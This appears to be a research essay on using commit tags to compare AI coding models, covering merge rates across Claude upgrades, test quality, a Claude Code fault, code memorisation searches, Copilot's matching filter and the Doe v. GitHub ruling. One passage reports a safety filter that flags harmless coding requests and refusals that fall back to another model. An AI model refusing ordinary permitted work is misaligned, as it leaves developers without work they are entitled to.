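The design assumes that nothing else changed for Fable 5 users alone on those dates. β₀ tests this assumption by comparing the suspension with the weeks before the release. Nobody had Fable 5 in either period, so β₀ should be close to zero. It was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is compatible with zero but larger in magnitude than the estimated effect of Fable 5.

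The two periods of access were also quite different. The first lasted three days, when people were trying out a new model. In the second, many subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, so they may have saved the model for particular tasks.

### Five upgrades

Hua also studied 1,208 developers who moved to a newer model in the same family. The analysis covers 15,442 pull requests and compares each developer's merge rate with the old model in the week before the new model's release to their rate with the new one in the week after.

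| Release, 2026 | Upgrade | Developers who switched | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro, points | Change in merge rate, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 115 | 10.9 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| 28 May | Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 113 | 4.9 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| 24 July | Opus 4.8 to 5 | 404 | 10.0 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| 22 September | Opus 5 to 5.5 | 458 | 10.7 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 118 | 18.1 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |

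Hua combined the five upgrades, weighting the more precise results more heavily, and found a change of −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Hua left out three other 2026 upgrades, two because too few of the developers who switched worked in other people's repositories and one because Hua had already looked at its data. Including all eight gives −0.4 (−1.4 to +0.6), so the choice of upgrades made little difference.

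Here the developers chose when to switch models, and the share of their pull requests in their own repositories rose from 64.3% to 74.5% at the same time. Hua also compared each developer's pull requests only with that person's earlier ones in the same repository, and found a drop of 1.2 points in the share merged (−2.3 to −0.02). This is weak evidence that newer models do worse, because the drop is barely statistically significant and Hua ran dozens of checks without adjusting for their number.

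Hua suggests that the upgrades made little difference because developers mostly give AI agents tasks that the older model could already do. If so, the newer models' advantage would show up mainly in harder work, which is rare in this data.

### What merges, failed checks and reverts measure

Hua set out to measure productivity, and a merge provides little evidence of safety. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the person who opened them, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. A merge therefore mostly shows that the person who requested the code was satisfied with it that day, and a flaw they didn't notice would not have prevented the merge.

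The merge rate also had little room to improve. In the week before an upgrade, 94.5% of pull requests were merged within seven days, and 83.8% of the developers had all of theirs merged, so a better model could not have raised those developers' rate.

Automated checks are a better sign of quality. These are the tests, builds and other programs that GitHub runs on a proposed change. About 85% of the pull requests in the upgrade analysis had such checks, and at least one check failed or timed out in 19% of those. After the upgrades, the share with a failed check changed by +0.3 percentage points (−1.4 to +2.0). The share rose significantly after one upgrade, from Opus 4.7 to 4.8, by 5.4 points (+1.1 to +9.7), but one such result among five upgrades could easily be chance.

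Hua found that the apparent fall in the failure rate after the release of Opus 5, from 22.8% to 11.0%, came from a change in which developers were opening pull requests. The fall disappeared when Hua compared each developer with their own earlier work. A researcher who looked only at the tags would have wrongly credited the new model with the improvement.

Reverts come closest to measuring defects, but developers reverted only 17 of the Fable 5 users' 5,878 merged pull requests within 30 days. The rate was 0.30% for both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The estimated effect of having access to Fable 5 was 0.0 percentage points, with an interval from −0.4 to +0.4, so the true revert rate could have more than doubled without the study detecting it. The study had no comparison group for reverts, because Hua looked for them only in the Fable 5 users' repositories.

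Hua considers the numbers of reverts before and after upgrades too small to interpret. Developers reverted 16 of the 7,471 pull requests merged in the week before an upgrade and two of the 7,229 merged in the week after, an apparent fall of almost 90% in the rate. Some of the later pull requests had also not been merged for the full 30 days when Hua collected the data.

### How well the model names held up

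Hua checked the model names by sampling 200 merged pull requests from the upgrade analysis and looking for commits by the same author in the same repository. The first search covered the week before each pull request. The names matched for 95% of pull requests from before an upgrade, but only 80% of those from after it, because the search often included days when only the older model existed.

Hua then narrowed the search to start one day before the pull request. This left 138 pull requests with commits that named a model, and agreement was 96% before the upgrades and 99% after. But 31% of these pull requests before the upgrades and 43% after also had nearby commits that named another model. The named model had therefore usually contributed, but in many cases it may not have written all the code. The extent of mixing is uncertain because Hua matched commits by author, repository and date,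 and some may have belonged to other work.

The check also compares one label with another, but Claude Code normally supplies the wording for both. Switching models just before the commit could therefore put the same wrong name in each.

When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8. If Claude Code still treats Fable 5 as the model in use after such a refusal, the trailer will credit Fable 5 with code that Opus 4.8 wrote. According to Hua, one in five Fable 5 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, another coding benchmark, fell back to Opus 4.8 after a refusal. Anthropic added a stricter filter when it restored Fable 5, and says that the filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Misattribution matters most for vulnerabilities, because the filter targets cybersecurity requests and security-related code may therefore be especially likely to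 be credited to the wrong model.

Very few pull requests named a model. Claude Code's default pull request text names only the tool, so Hua's search found a model only where the developer had put the co-author line in the description, such as by reusing the commit message. In a sample of 1,219 merged pull requests whose commits named a Claude model, only 1.0% also named one in the description, while 76.7% had only the default text.

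That 1% seems fairly typical in its merge rate, which in the weeks around the suspension was within 1.5 points of the rate for pull requests with the default text. In other weeks the gap was as large as 6.1 points, far more than the differences between models that Hua was trying to measure. A study could avoid depending on this small group by reading the model names from commits, as Quispe and Xu did.

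Developers also tagged less of their work during the suspension. Of the Fable 5 users' pull requests, 16.5% had a Claude line in the three days of access, 6.7% during the suspension and 8.1% afterwards. Some may have taken their harder tasks to another company's tool. To check, Hua repeated the analysis on all of these developers' pull requests, tagged or not, and got +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). This is only slightly reassuring, because Fable 5 was named in 14% of those pull requests at first and 2% after access returned, so even a large effect would have been hard to see.

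### How a lead can come from the developers

Some public leaderboards rank coding agents by merge rate. To see how two models would rank by this measure, Hua collected 8,686 pull requests that named Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 on seven Wednesdays in July and August, and compared the models in four ways.

| Comparison | Opus 4.8's lead in merge rate, points |
|---|---|
| All pull requests together | 2.6 (0.5 to 4.6) |
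| Adjusted for the date | 2.3 (0.3 to 4.2) |
| Within the same developer | 2.1 (−0.6 to 4.9) |
| Within the same developer and repository | 0.9 (−1.7 to 3.5) |

Opus 4.8 had a merge rate of 91.7%, compared with 89.2% for Fable 5, a statistically significant difference. About two-thirds of that lead disappeared when Hua compared the models within the same developer and repository. The interval for this comparison still includes 2.6 points, so the data can't rule out a real lead of that size. But a leaderboard based on the raw merge rates would have shown a clear win for Opus 4.8, which had the lower benchmark score.

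A lead like this can arise even if the models are equally good. Suppose a hobbyist merges 98% of pull requests and a company team merges 80%, whichever model they use. If the hobbyist made 90 of 100 Opus pull requests and 50 of 100 Fable pull requests, and the team made the rest, the merge rates would be 96% for Opus and 89% for Fable. The 7-point gap would come entirely from the hobbyist's larger share of the Opus pull requests. Defect rates could differ in the same way if projects with strict review used one model more often.

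Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, measured how much pull request outcomes depend on the repository, using AIDev's pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. The main outcome was the time until someone merged or closed each pull request. Russo split the variation in these times into variation between repositories and variation within them. If one repository usually takes two hours and another two days, and each is fairly consistent, most of the variation is between repositories.

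Across 392 repositories, about 39% of the variation was between repositories, even after Russo adjusted for the coding agent, the size and type of the change, and the project's popularity, language, age and size. Without one unusual repository, the share would be 31%. Most of the repositories (285 of 392) had pull requests from only one agent, so for them the effects of the agent and the repository can't be separated.

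Russo also compared agents' pull requests with human ones in 280 repositories. A repository one standard deviation slower than average took about 2.8 times as long as a typical one to handle an agent's pull request, and 2.2 times as long to handle a human one. Projects therefore differ more in how they handle AI code than in how they handle human code. Using a project's human pull requests as a baseline would probably correct for only part of the project's influence on an agent's results.

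Russo's data covers waiting times rather than defects, and tools rather than models. Still, projects that differ this much in how they handle changes probably also differ in how many mistakes they catch. These differences are less of a problem when comparing Claude versions, because the same developer often uses more than one version in the same project. In Hua's data from seven Wednesdays, 226 developers had used both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

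### Giving two generations the same tasks

A controlled experiment can remove the influence of the developer and the project. In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) gave four models the 300 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Lite. All four used the same agent program, with a limit of $0.50 per task. The researchers then scanned the successful patches with CodeQL and counted the warnings each patch added, minus those it removed.

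| Family | Earlier model, tasks solved | Later model, tasks solved | Solved by both | Same CodeQL result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Sonnet 4, 108 | Opus 4.6, 133 | 71 | 66 of 71 |
| DeepSeek | R1, 79 | V3.2, 133 | 56 | 52 of 56 |

The later models solved more tasks, but on the tasks that both models in a family solved, their patches nearly always scored the same on this measure. When Sun and colleagues compared everything each model had solved, they found a small but statistically significant difference in the warnings (*p* = 0.039). The difference disappeared when they compared only the tasks both models solved. Opus 4.8's lead similarly shrank when Hua matched developers and repositories. The two Claude models had solved different sets of problems. Of the 71 tasks they both solved, 57 came from the web framework Django, while half of the 62 that only Opus 4.6 solved came from the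 mathematics library SymPy.

This doesn't show that the models are equally good. With only five Claude pairs that differed, the test could not have reached significance even if all five had favoured the same model. Opus 4.6 also belongs to a larger and more expensive class of Claude models than Sonnet 4, so a difference between them might have come from the model class rather than the newer generation. The comparison also excludes tasks that only one model could solve, and quality may differ most on the harder ones.

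CodeQL counted 50.5% of the original human fixes as making the code worse, compared with 5.3% to 14.8% of the models' patches for the same tasks. This gap is a reason for caution about the measure. Project maintainers had accepted the human fixes, so the gap is more likely due to the human fixes changing more code than to their being several times as bad.

### Older and newer Claude models in one project

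*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (Leith, 2026) used tags to compare the quality of automated tests written by older and newer Claude models within a single project. Automated tests are small programs that check whether other code works. A bad test can let later bugs through, though it doesn't break the software itself.

The project was Quay, a service maintained by Red Hat for storing packaged software. Many of its commits have a Claude trailer with a model version. Where a merge had combined several commits, Leith could recover the originals from GitHub. AI agents scored each test on seven questions, such as whether it checks the behavior described. A panel of three more agents reviewed every test initially rated as critically flawed, and Leith reports that a person verified the critical flaws.

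Another project in the study shows what "critical" means. A program had three ways to look up a file, and a test was supposed to confirm that it tried an exact match first. But the test data contained only one file, which the other methods would also have found. Leith deleted the exact-match code, and the test still passed.

| Models named in the trailer | Quay tests scored | Critically flawed | Moderately flawed |
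|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and earlier | 233 | 24 (10.3%) | 67 (28.8%) |
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 214 | 8 (3.7%) | 39 (18.2%) |

The older models' tests were 2.8 times as likely to be critically flawed. If every test were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 2 to 11 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because Claude often added several tests in one commit, and these may share a mistake.

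This is the best sign so far that tags can be used to detect a difference in quality between model generations. Leith kept the project the same and looked at the code itself, whereas Hua had to rely on what developers did with it. But people may have used Claude differently when the older tests were written. A Quay maintainer told Leith that Claude Code now works largely on its own from a ticket number, with explicit instructions to write two kinds of test. If the maintainers introduced or improved those instructions around the time they changed models, the instructions may explain some of the improvement.

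Quay provides weaker support for Leith's main conclusion, that newer Claude models write tests no weaker than human ones. The human tests came from other projects, including Django, where 1.5% were critically flawed. Given the data, Quay's rate could be up to 4.8 percentage points higher than Django's, which would make it several times as high.

Suitable projects are also scarce. Leith looked for open-source projects with more than 100 Python tests that were tagged with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 or a later model and written alongside the code they check. The search found only two main candidates, Quay and the automation tool AWX. All of AWX's tagged tests came from the newer models, so only Quay allowed a comparison over time.

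### Would tags have revealed the Claude Code fault?

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude had become worse at programming, as Nolan (2026) reported on 14 April in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. An AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in the company's products.

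| Dates, 2026 | Change | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March to 10 April | Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 16 to 20 April | Instruction to keep messages short | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

User reports exposed the problems, which Anthropic's own evaluations didn't reproduce at first. A broader set of evaluations later showed that the instruction to keep messages short caused a 3% drop on one of them. It is unclear whether public tags could also have exposed the problems.

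Public repository data probably could not have revealed the changes in time. Reverts and bug fixes take weeks or months to appear, and the last change was live for only four days. Static analysis is faster, but the effect may have been too small to detect. In Liu and colleagues' data, 11.5% of Claude's tagged commits introduced at least one issue. A 3% relative increase would raise this to 11.8%, and a slightly different mix of projects could produce the same change.

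Hua's data covers the last change, which Anthropic shipped on the same day as Opus 4.7. The merge rate fell by 4.1 points among developers who moved to that model, the largest fall of the five upgrades, and Hua mentions the fault as a possible reason. But the interval ran from −9.7 to +1.6, and the fault affected only about half of the week after the release. If it had lowered the merge rate by 3 points while it lasted, the average for the week would have fallen by about 1.5 points, far too little to detect with 115 developers.

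A comparison group would not have helped much either. Hua's comparison group was 27 developers who stayed on Sonnet 4.6, and their merge rate fell by 8.5 points (−18.8 to +1.9). The fault also affected Sonnet 4.6, so subtracting their change could have hidden the fault's effect. The same models running in other companies' tools would be a better comparison, because those tools use Anthropic's API, which Anthropic says the fault did not affect. But the tools' default tags generally leave out the model's name.

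Some of the affected users also said they had cancelled their subscriptions. If the people with the worst results stopped using Claude Code, their later work would be missing from the tagged data, and the remaining commits would make results look better than they were for the typical user.

Even if the number of defects had clearly risen in March, researchers relying on the trailers would have blamed Opus 4.6 for a change in the tool around it. They could separate the effects of the model and the tool if trailers also recorded the tool's version and the effort level. Anthropic fixed the reasoning bug in version 2.1.101 and removed the instruction in version 2.1.116. Comparing versions would be more precise than comparing dates because people update at different times.

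Now that the dates are public, researchers could use the change in default effort as an experiment, like the Fable 5 suspension. Anthropic lowered the setting for everyone at once and later restored it, and most users kept the default. A study could compare commits that name Opus 4.6 from before 4 March, from 4 to 25 March, and from the days between the bug fix on 10 April and the new instruction on 16 April. Developers using an older model could serve as the comparison group, though there may be too few of them. In Hua's search, 9,724 pull requests from March named Opus 4.6 and only 185 named Opus 4.5.

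## Looking for copied training data in tagged code

Researchers looking for copied training data in tagged commits have to decide how similar two passages must be to count as a copy, then rule out ordinary reasons for two programs to share the same lines.

### What counts as a copy

*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) counts a passage as memorised, under one definition, if the model reproduces it exactly when given the text that preceded it in the training data. Researchers who have only a commit can't run this test, because they lack the prompt and usually the training data. They have to judge whether the code was memorised by how closely it resembles older code.

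*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard scale with four types of resemblance. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type | What differs from the original | Version of `total = price * count` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spacing, comments or layout | `total=price*count` |
| 2 | Names or fixed values | `cost = rate * n` |
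| 3 | Some of the statements | `total = price * count + tax` |
| 4 | The whole approach, though the result is the same | `total = sum([price] * count)` |

Regurgitation includes types 1 and 2 and the closest cases of type 3. Gurioli and colleagues search only for types 1 and 2, because a looser resemblance may come from many sources at once. Counting only exact copies would be too strict, since renaming one variable would hide a copied function. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites a similar objection from earlier research.

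A match also has to be long enough to suggest copying. In an early study of Copilot, GitHub (2021) required an overlap with the training data of at least 60 "words" (about six lines of code), counting each punctuation mark as a word. An automated search of 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot made to GitHub and Microsoft staff found 473 that met this threshold, or 185 after removing near-duplicates.

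The researcher sorted those 185 by hand and set aside 144 because they were only repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or the usual way of doing a common task. The other 41 seemed to be copied from particular code.

GitHub's documentation suggests checking that Copilot's matching feature works by asking for FizzBuzz, a beginners' counting exercise. The sample log lists a match with a file under GPL-3.0, an open-source licence with strict conditions. So many people have written FizzBuzz that the match is almost no evidence of where the code came from. A passage is more distinctive if it contains arbitrary choices, such as an odd variable name, a joke in a comment or a misspelling.

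### Licences, secrets and old flaws

Public code usually comes with conditions. According to the US appeals court ruling in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026), one of the most common is attribution, which requires any copy to include the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice. Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, also restrict how people may license code that builds on the original. A developer who accepts a copied passage from a model may breach these terms without knowing the original exists. This risk has led some projects to ban AI code.

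Models can also reproduce secrets, such as the API keys that programs use like passwords to connect to online services. Developers sometimes publish these keys by mistake. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that extracted such secrets from code models.

An old vulnerability could spread in the same way. If a model learned a function from code that predated a security fix, it might reproduce the flawed version years later. The original project's advisory wouldn't list the new project, so the new project's users would get no warning. This is plausible, but the controlled studies described below don't measure how often it happens.

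### Measuring a rate from tagged commits

A study of one model could proceed as follows:

1. Take the lines that each tagged commit adds, leaving out generated files, bundled libraries and code that was already elsewhere in the project.
2. Search for those lines in an archive of code published before the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends.
3. Discard matches with code that many people write independently.
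4. Find the licence of each remaining match and check whether the commit includes the notice it requires.
5. Repeat the search on human commits of similar size from the same project, and subtract their match rate from the model's.

Comparing every commit with every archived file would take far too long, so search programs reduce code to fingerprints. Winnowing, a method that universities have long used to catch plagiarism, first removes spaces and comments. It then cuts the text into overlapping pieces, five characters long in Gurioli and colleagues' version, so `total=price` becomes `total`, `otal=`, `tal=p` and so on. The program converts each piece to a number and keeps the smallest of every four in a row. If the first four numbers were 71, 18, 45 and 62, it would keep 18. Two files that share a long enough passage will always have at least one of the kept numbers in common.

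Winnowing slows down roughly in proportion to the size of the archive, so Gurioli and colleagues use a neural network to pick the 100 most similar snippets and apply Winnowing only to those. They scored each search as 1 if the true source came first in the results, ½ if it came second, and so on. With 100,000 snippets in the archive, the average score was 0.35 for passages of 15 tokens (roughly, words and symbols), 0.69 for 30 tokens and 0.90 for 60. A tool that relies on exact matches scored 0.44 at 60 tokens when some names had been changed.

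These scores are encouraging, but they only measure how well the method finds a source that exists, because every test passage came from the archive. The method could also suggest a convincing source for code that somebody wrote from scratch, and the test doesn't measure how often that would happen. This is the more important error when real copies are rare. A full archive would also be many thousands of times larger and contain many more accidental matches.

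Training cutoffs complicate comparisons between models. A newer model usually has a later cutoff, so its archive contains more code and will produce more chance matches. Searching the same archive for code from human commits would correct for this, if done separately for each model.

Discarding common code can also remove real copying, because models mostly memorise code that they see many times. In GitHub's study, all 41 quotations appeared in at least ten public files and 35 appeared in more than a hundred, so discarding anything found in over a hundred files would have removed 85% of the real cases. A file count also doesn't show whether 200 projects copied a passage from one library or 200 people wrote it independently. Tracing the passage's earliest appearance could help, since copies of a single original tend to share its comments and odd names.

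No published study seems to have applied this procedure to tagged commits. The data needed to do so exist, because Khosravani and Mockus have identified the commits and the archive they searched also contains older code.

### How chance matches hide real ones

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model has 100,000 tagged commits, and 20 of them contain a regurgitated passage. The search finds all 20, but it also flags 1% of the other commits by chance. The same projects have 100,000 human commits, which contain no regurgitated passages and are flagged by chance at the same rate.

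| | Tagged commits | Human commits |
|---|---|---|
| Commits searched | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Regurgitated passages found | 20 | 0 |
| Chance matches | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total flagged | 1,020 | 1,000 |

Only 2% of the tagged commits that were flagged contain a real copy. Subtracting the human count gives the right answer here, but two counts of this size would normally differ by up to about 90 by chance alone, so the study could easily find more apparent copying in the human commits than in the tagged ones.

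A small difference between the groups would distort the comparison even more. If the tagged commits were slightly longer and their rate of chance matches were 1.1%, they would have 100 extra false matches, five times the number of real copies.

Reading the flagged commits by hand would remove many of the chance matches, as it did in GitHub's study. At five minutes each, 2,020 commits would take about 170 hours. The readers shouldn't know which commits have tags, because they might be quicker to see copying in code they believe an AI wrote.

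### Where a genuine copy came from

Even a long, distinctive match doesn't prove that the model memorised the passage. The developer may have pasted the code in before committing, and a trailer covers human-written lines too. Gurioli and colleagues say that their method doesn't establish memorisation.

The AI may also have read the passage while it was working. An agent with internet access can open the original project and copy from it, and an agent without it can still read the libraries installed on the developer's computer. In an online reply to a user who had apparently recognised their own code, Ryan, a member of the Copilot product team, said that Copilot could have drawn on similar files open in the editor, or that the code might appear many times in public repositories.

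A model may be more likely to copy code when the file already contains copied code. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses* (2025) describes a test for this in which GPT-4 must write the one missing method of a Java class that otherwise matches a copyleft project. In a real repository, a person might have copied the first nine methods and a model might have reproduced the tenth. A search would find ten copied methods, but the tag might cover only the last.

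How the passage got into the code makes little difference to the project's licence obligations, but it matters a great deal when measuring a model's regurgitation rate. An agent that copies from a web page would probably do the same if it ran on another model. Session logs could show whether the agent had opened the source, but most tagged commits don't link to these logs.

### What controlled tests have found

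Researchers can avoid most of these problems by running the model themselves. Meeus and colleagues tested four open models whose developers had published the training data and earlier versions of the model. They gave each model the start of a function it had seen late in training, along with up to 250 tokens of the code before it, and compared its completion with the original. They gave the same prompt to an earlier version that hadn't yet trained on that data. If only the later version reproduced the function, the extra training was probably responsible.

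For one set of Python functions, the later version of the largest model came close to the original text in 1.6% of cases, but the earlier version already did so in 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions passed the full test, which required a match from the later version and none from the earlier one. Across all the models and languages, this share ranged from 0.3% to 1.0%. Counting every close match as an effect of that training would have overstated the effect about threefold in the Python case. But the earlier version may have been trained on copies of some functions from elsewhere, so some of its matches could be memorised too.

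The researchers also looked for functions that a model had rewritten but that still behaved like the original. An AI agent ran both versions on about ten different inputs and checked whether the results agreed at least 80% of the time. By this test, the models had memorised the logic of another 0.3% to 3.4% of functions that text matching missed. In one case, a model completely reorganised a function's code but reproduced the values stored in it for particular cities. A search of tagged commits for matching text would miss such cases.

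These percentages are much higher than the rate in GitHub's study, which found 41 quotations in 453,780 suggestions, or about 0.009%. The two studies used different models and different prompts. Meeus and colleagues prompted with the exact code that came before each function in the training data, whereas developers mostly work on code that was not in the training data. GitHub found that Copilot quoted mainly near the start of a file, when it had little context.

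In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) asked 13 recent commercial models to rebuild 186 public software projects from a written specification, without internet access. They then divided each model's code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens, about one line each, and calculated the share that also appeared in the original project.

| Model | Highest overlap on any project | Projects over 50% | Projects over 75% |
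|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| Six other models | 11% to 32% | 0 | 0 |

The study has no human comparison, but comparing the models with each other provides a rough check. Eight of them never exceeded 33% overlap, so the specifications alone are unlikely to explain overlaps above 90%. Fable 5 completed the projects with over 50% overlap about as often as the other projects, so recalling the original didn't reliably help.

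Claude Code's trailers distinguish between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so a study of tagged commits might be able to detect the gap between them if it carried over to ordinary work. It may well not, because rebuilding a known project from its description makes a model more likely to recall it, and most commits add something to a project that has no public original. Ding and colleagues also measured overlap in only one attempt per model at each project.

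*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) reports that the choice of model strongly affected how much code researchers could recover. The models were especially likely to memorise licence texts, which appear in many repositories, but they also memorised documentation and some unique passages. Standard licence texts could therefore make up a large share of the matches unless researchers remove them before searching. LiCoEval, a 2025 benchmark cited in *CodeGenLink* (2025), tests whether models comply with licences when they generate code. Before committing generated code, a developer could use CodeGenLink itself to look for the code's likely origin and licence.

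Memorisation can also distort the benchmarks that companies use to compare models. According to Meeus and colleagues, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench, after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions almost word for word.

### Filters that remove matches first

Some copied code never reaches a repository because the coding tool blocks it. In June 2022, GitHub added an optional filter to Copilot that checks suggestions of 150 characters or more against public code, ignoring differences in spacing (GitHub's *Preview*, 2022). According to GitHub, the filter cuts short or discards matching suggestions.

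GitHub (2023) announced a test version of Copilot that could show developers where matching code appears and under which licences, instead of blocking it. According to GitHub, users can now choose to block matches or allow them with this notice. Matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions, but GitHub warns that the search covers only public repositories on its own site. For inline suggestions, the notice appears only if the developer accepts the suggestion without any changes.

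The filter makes a model's measured copying rate depend on the tool around it. Suppose the same model produces ten long copies in Copilot and ten in a tool with no filter. If Copilot's filter blocked nine, a search of the commits would find one copy from Copilot and ten from the other tool. Commits don't record whether the filter was on, so a researcher couldn't correct for it. The filter also blocks coincidental matches, so even the chance rate would differ between the two tools.

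A very low match rate in Copilot commits would therefore be good news for the projects that received the code, but weak evidence that the model had memorised little. Copied passages just under 150 characters could still appear in commits, and a study with a lower minimum match length might find them.

### The Copilot lawsuit

The main US court case about copied code in AI output began in 2022, when a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. They alleged that Copilot and Codex could reproduce their published code without the attribution its licences required, and gave examples they described as essentially word-for-word copies. They relied partly on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing or altering copyright information such as an author's name or licence terms.

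The trial court dismissed this claim because the copies weren't identical to the originals, and in September 2024 it allowed an early appeal on the point. *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (Sinatra, 2024) describes the rule as requiring the work that lost its copyright information to be identical to the original.

On 16 September 2026, the appeals court upheld the dismissal. Judge Miller, who wrote the opinion, accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of harm to sue. But the court held that the tools create new works that never contained the copyright information, so they don't remove it from an existing copy. The court declined to consider a separate argument about removing this information during training because the programmers had not preserved that argument for appeal.

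The ruling is not a general approval of AI-generated code, and the appeal did not cover two claims for breach of contract. CCIA, a trade group that supported GitHub in the case, acknowledges in *Doe v. Github* (2026) that AI output can still lead to liability under copyright law or the same Act. It also says that close similarity between two works can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed the copyright information.

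In a study of tagged commits, therefore, a matching passage without its licence notice isn't enough to show a violation of section 1202(b), though it may still breach the original licence. A researcher should report such cases as copies with missing notices and leave the legal conclusion to a court.

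## What a rate for each model would require

A defect rate calculated directly from tagged commits can be wrong because the comparison group contains untagged AI code, because tags are more or less common on defective code than on sound code, or because the sample is too small. Each problem has a simple formula, but most of the formulas need numbers that public repositories don't contain. The numbers in the examples below are assumed, except where a study measured them.

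### Untagged AI code in the comparison group

Suppose 10% of commits have a tag and AI really wrote 40%. If every tag is correct, AI also wrote another 30% of all commits, which carry no tag. These make up a third of the 90% without tags, so a third of the supposedly human comparison group is AI code. The earlier formula for the observed gap assumed that every tag was correct. This version also allows for wrong tags:

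*c* = (*A* − *q* × *T*) ÷ (1 − *T*)

observed gap = (*q* − *c*) × (*a* − *h*)

*T* is the share of commits with a tag, and *A* is the share that AI wrote. *q* is the precision of the tags, and *c* is the share of untagged commits that AI wrote. *a* and *h* are the true defect rates of AI and human code. The observed gap is two-thirds of the true gap if *q* is 100%, and 57% of it if *q* is 91%. Khosravani and Mockus measured 91% precision for commit-message signatures in their later period.

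Researchers who know *A* can reverse the calculation. Suppose 10% of commits have tags, all correct, and a study finds defects in 4% of tagged commits and 2.67% of untagged ones. The table shows how the conclusion depends on *A*.

| AI's true share of all commits | AI's share of untagged commits | Human defect rate after correction | Risk of AI code relative to human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 2.67% | 1.5 times |
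| 20% | 11% | 2.5% | 1.6 times |
| 40% | 33% | 2.0% | 2 times |
| 55% | 50% | 1.3% | 3 times |
| 70% | 67% | 0% | No limit |

The same measurements could therefore mean that AI code is 1.5 times or three times as risky as human code. They do limit *A* to at most 70%, because the human defect rate would be negative if AI had written more of the commits than that. All of this assumes untagged AI code is as defective as tagged AI code.

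Comparing two tagged models does not require the human group, but some trailers name the wrong model. If a share *e* of each model's tagged commits is the other's work, the observed gap is 1 − 2*e* times the true gap. If *e* is 10%, true rates of 5% and 3% would appear as 4.8% and 3.2%. Hua notes that such mixing usually narrows a difference, but could bias the result in either direction if wrong names are more common among pull requests with one outcome.

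### When tagging depends on quality

Suppose 5% of a model's commits are defective, and tags survive on 80% of the defective commits but only 50% of the sound ones. Bayes' rule gives the defect rate among the tagged commits:

observed rate = *d* × *s*₁ ÷ (*d* × *s*₁ + (1 − *d*) × *s*₀)

*d* is the true defect rate, *s*₁ is the share of defective commits that keep their tags, and *s*₀ is the share of sound commits that do. The result is 0.04 ÷ 0.515, or 7.8%. The table compares this model with an equally safe one whose tags are biased the other way.

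| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Defective commits | 500 | 500 |
| Defective commits with tags | 400 (80%) | 250 (50%) |
| Sound commits with tags | 4,750 (50%) | 7,600 (80%) |
| Observed defect rate | 7.8% | 3.2% |

Model A looks 2.4 times as risky as Model B, although their true rates are identical.

This can happen even if nobody knows which commits are defective. Model A's figures could arise if half of its code came from hurried teams with a 9% defect rate, who left 87% of the tags in place, and half from careful teams with a 1% defect rate, who left only 16%. The careful teams might lose more tags because they rewrite their commit messages before merging.

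A larger sample doesn't reduce this bias. When defects are rare, the observed rate is roughly the true rate multiplied by the ratio *s*₁ ÷ *s*₀, which is 1.6 for Model A. If another model had the same ratio, both rates would be too high by the same factor and the comparison would still be fair. Claude versions share a tool and a default trailer, which is a good reason to compare them with each other. Comparing Claude with a model whose users type their own tags is much less reliable.

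Even among Claude users, a few people can have a large effect on which work has a usable tag. After Fable 5 returned, 33.7% of the pull requests that Hua collected from earlier users of the model had a Claude line without a model name. One developer's custom footer accounted for 82% of these.

### How many changes are enough?

To compare two models' rates, a study needs about *n* changes from each:

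*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' true rates. *z*₁ is 1.96 if the researchers accept a 5% chance of finding a difference between models that are equally good. *z*₂ is 0.84 if they want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the given size (80% power).

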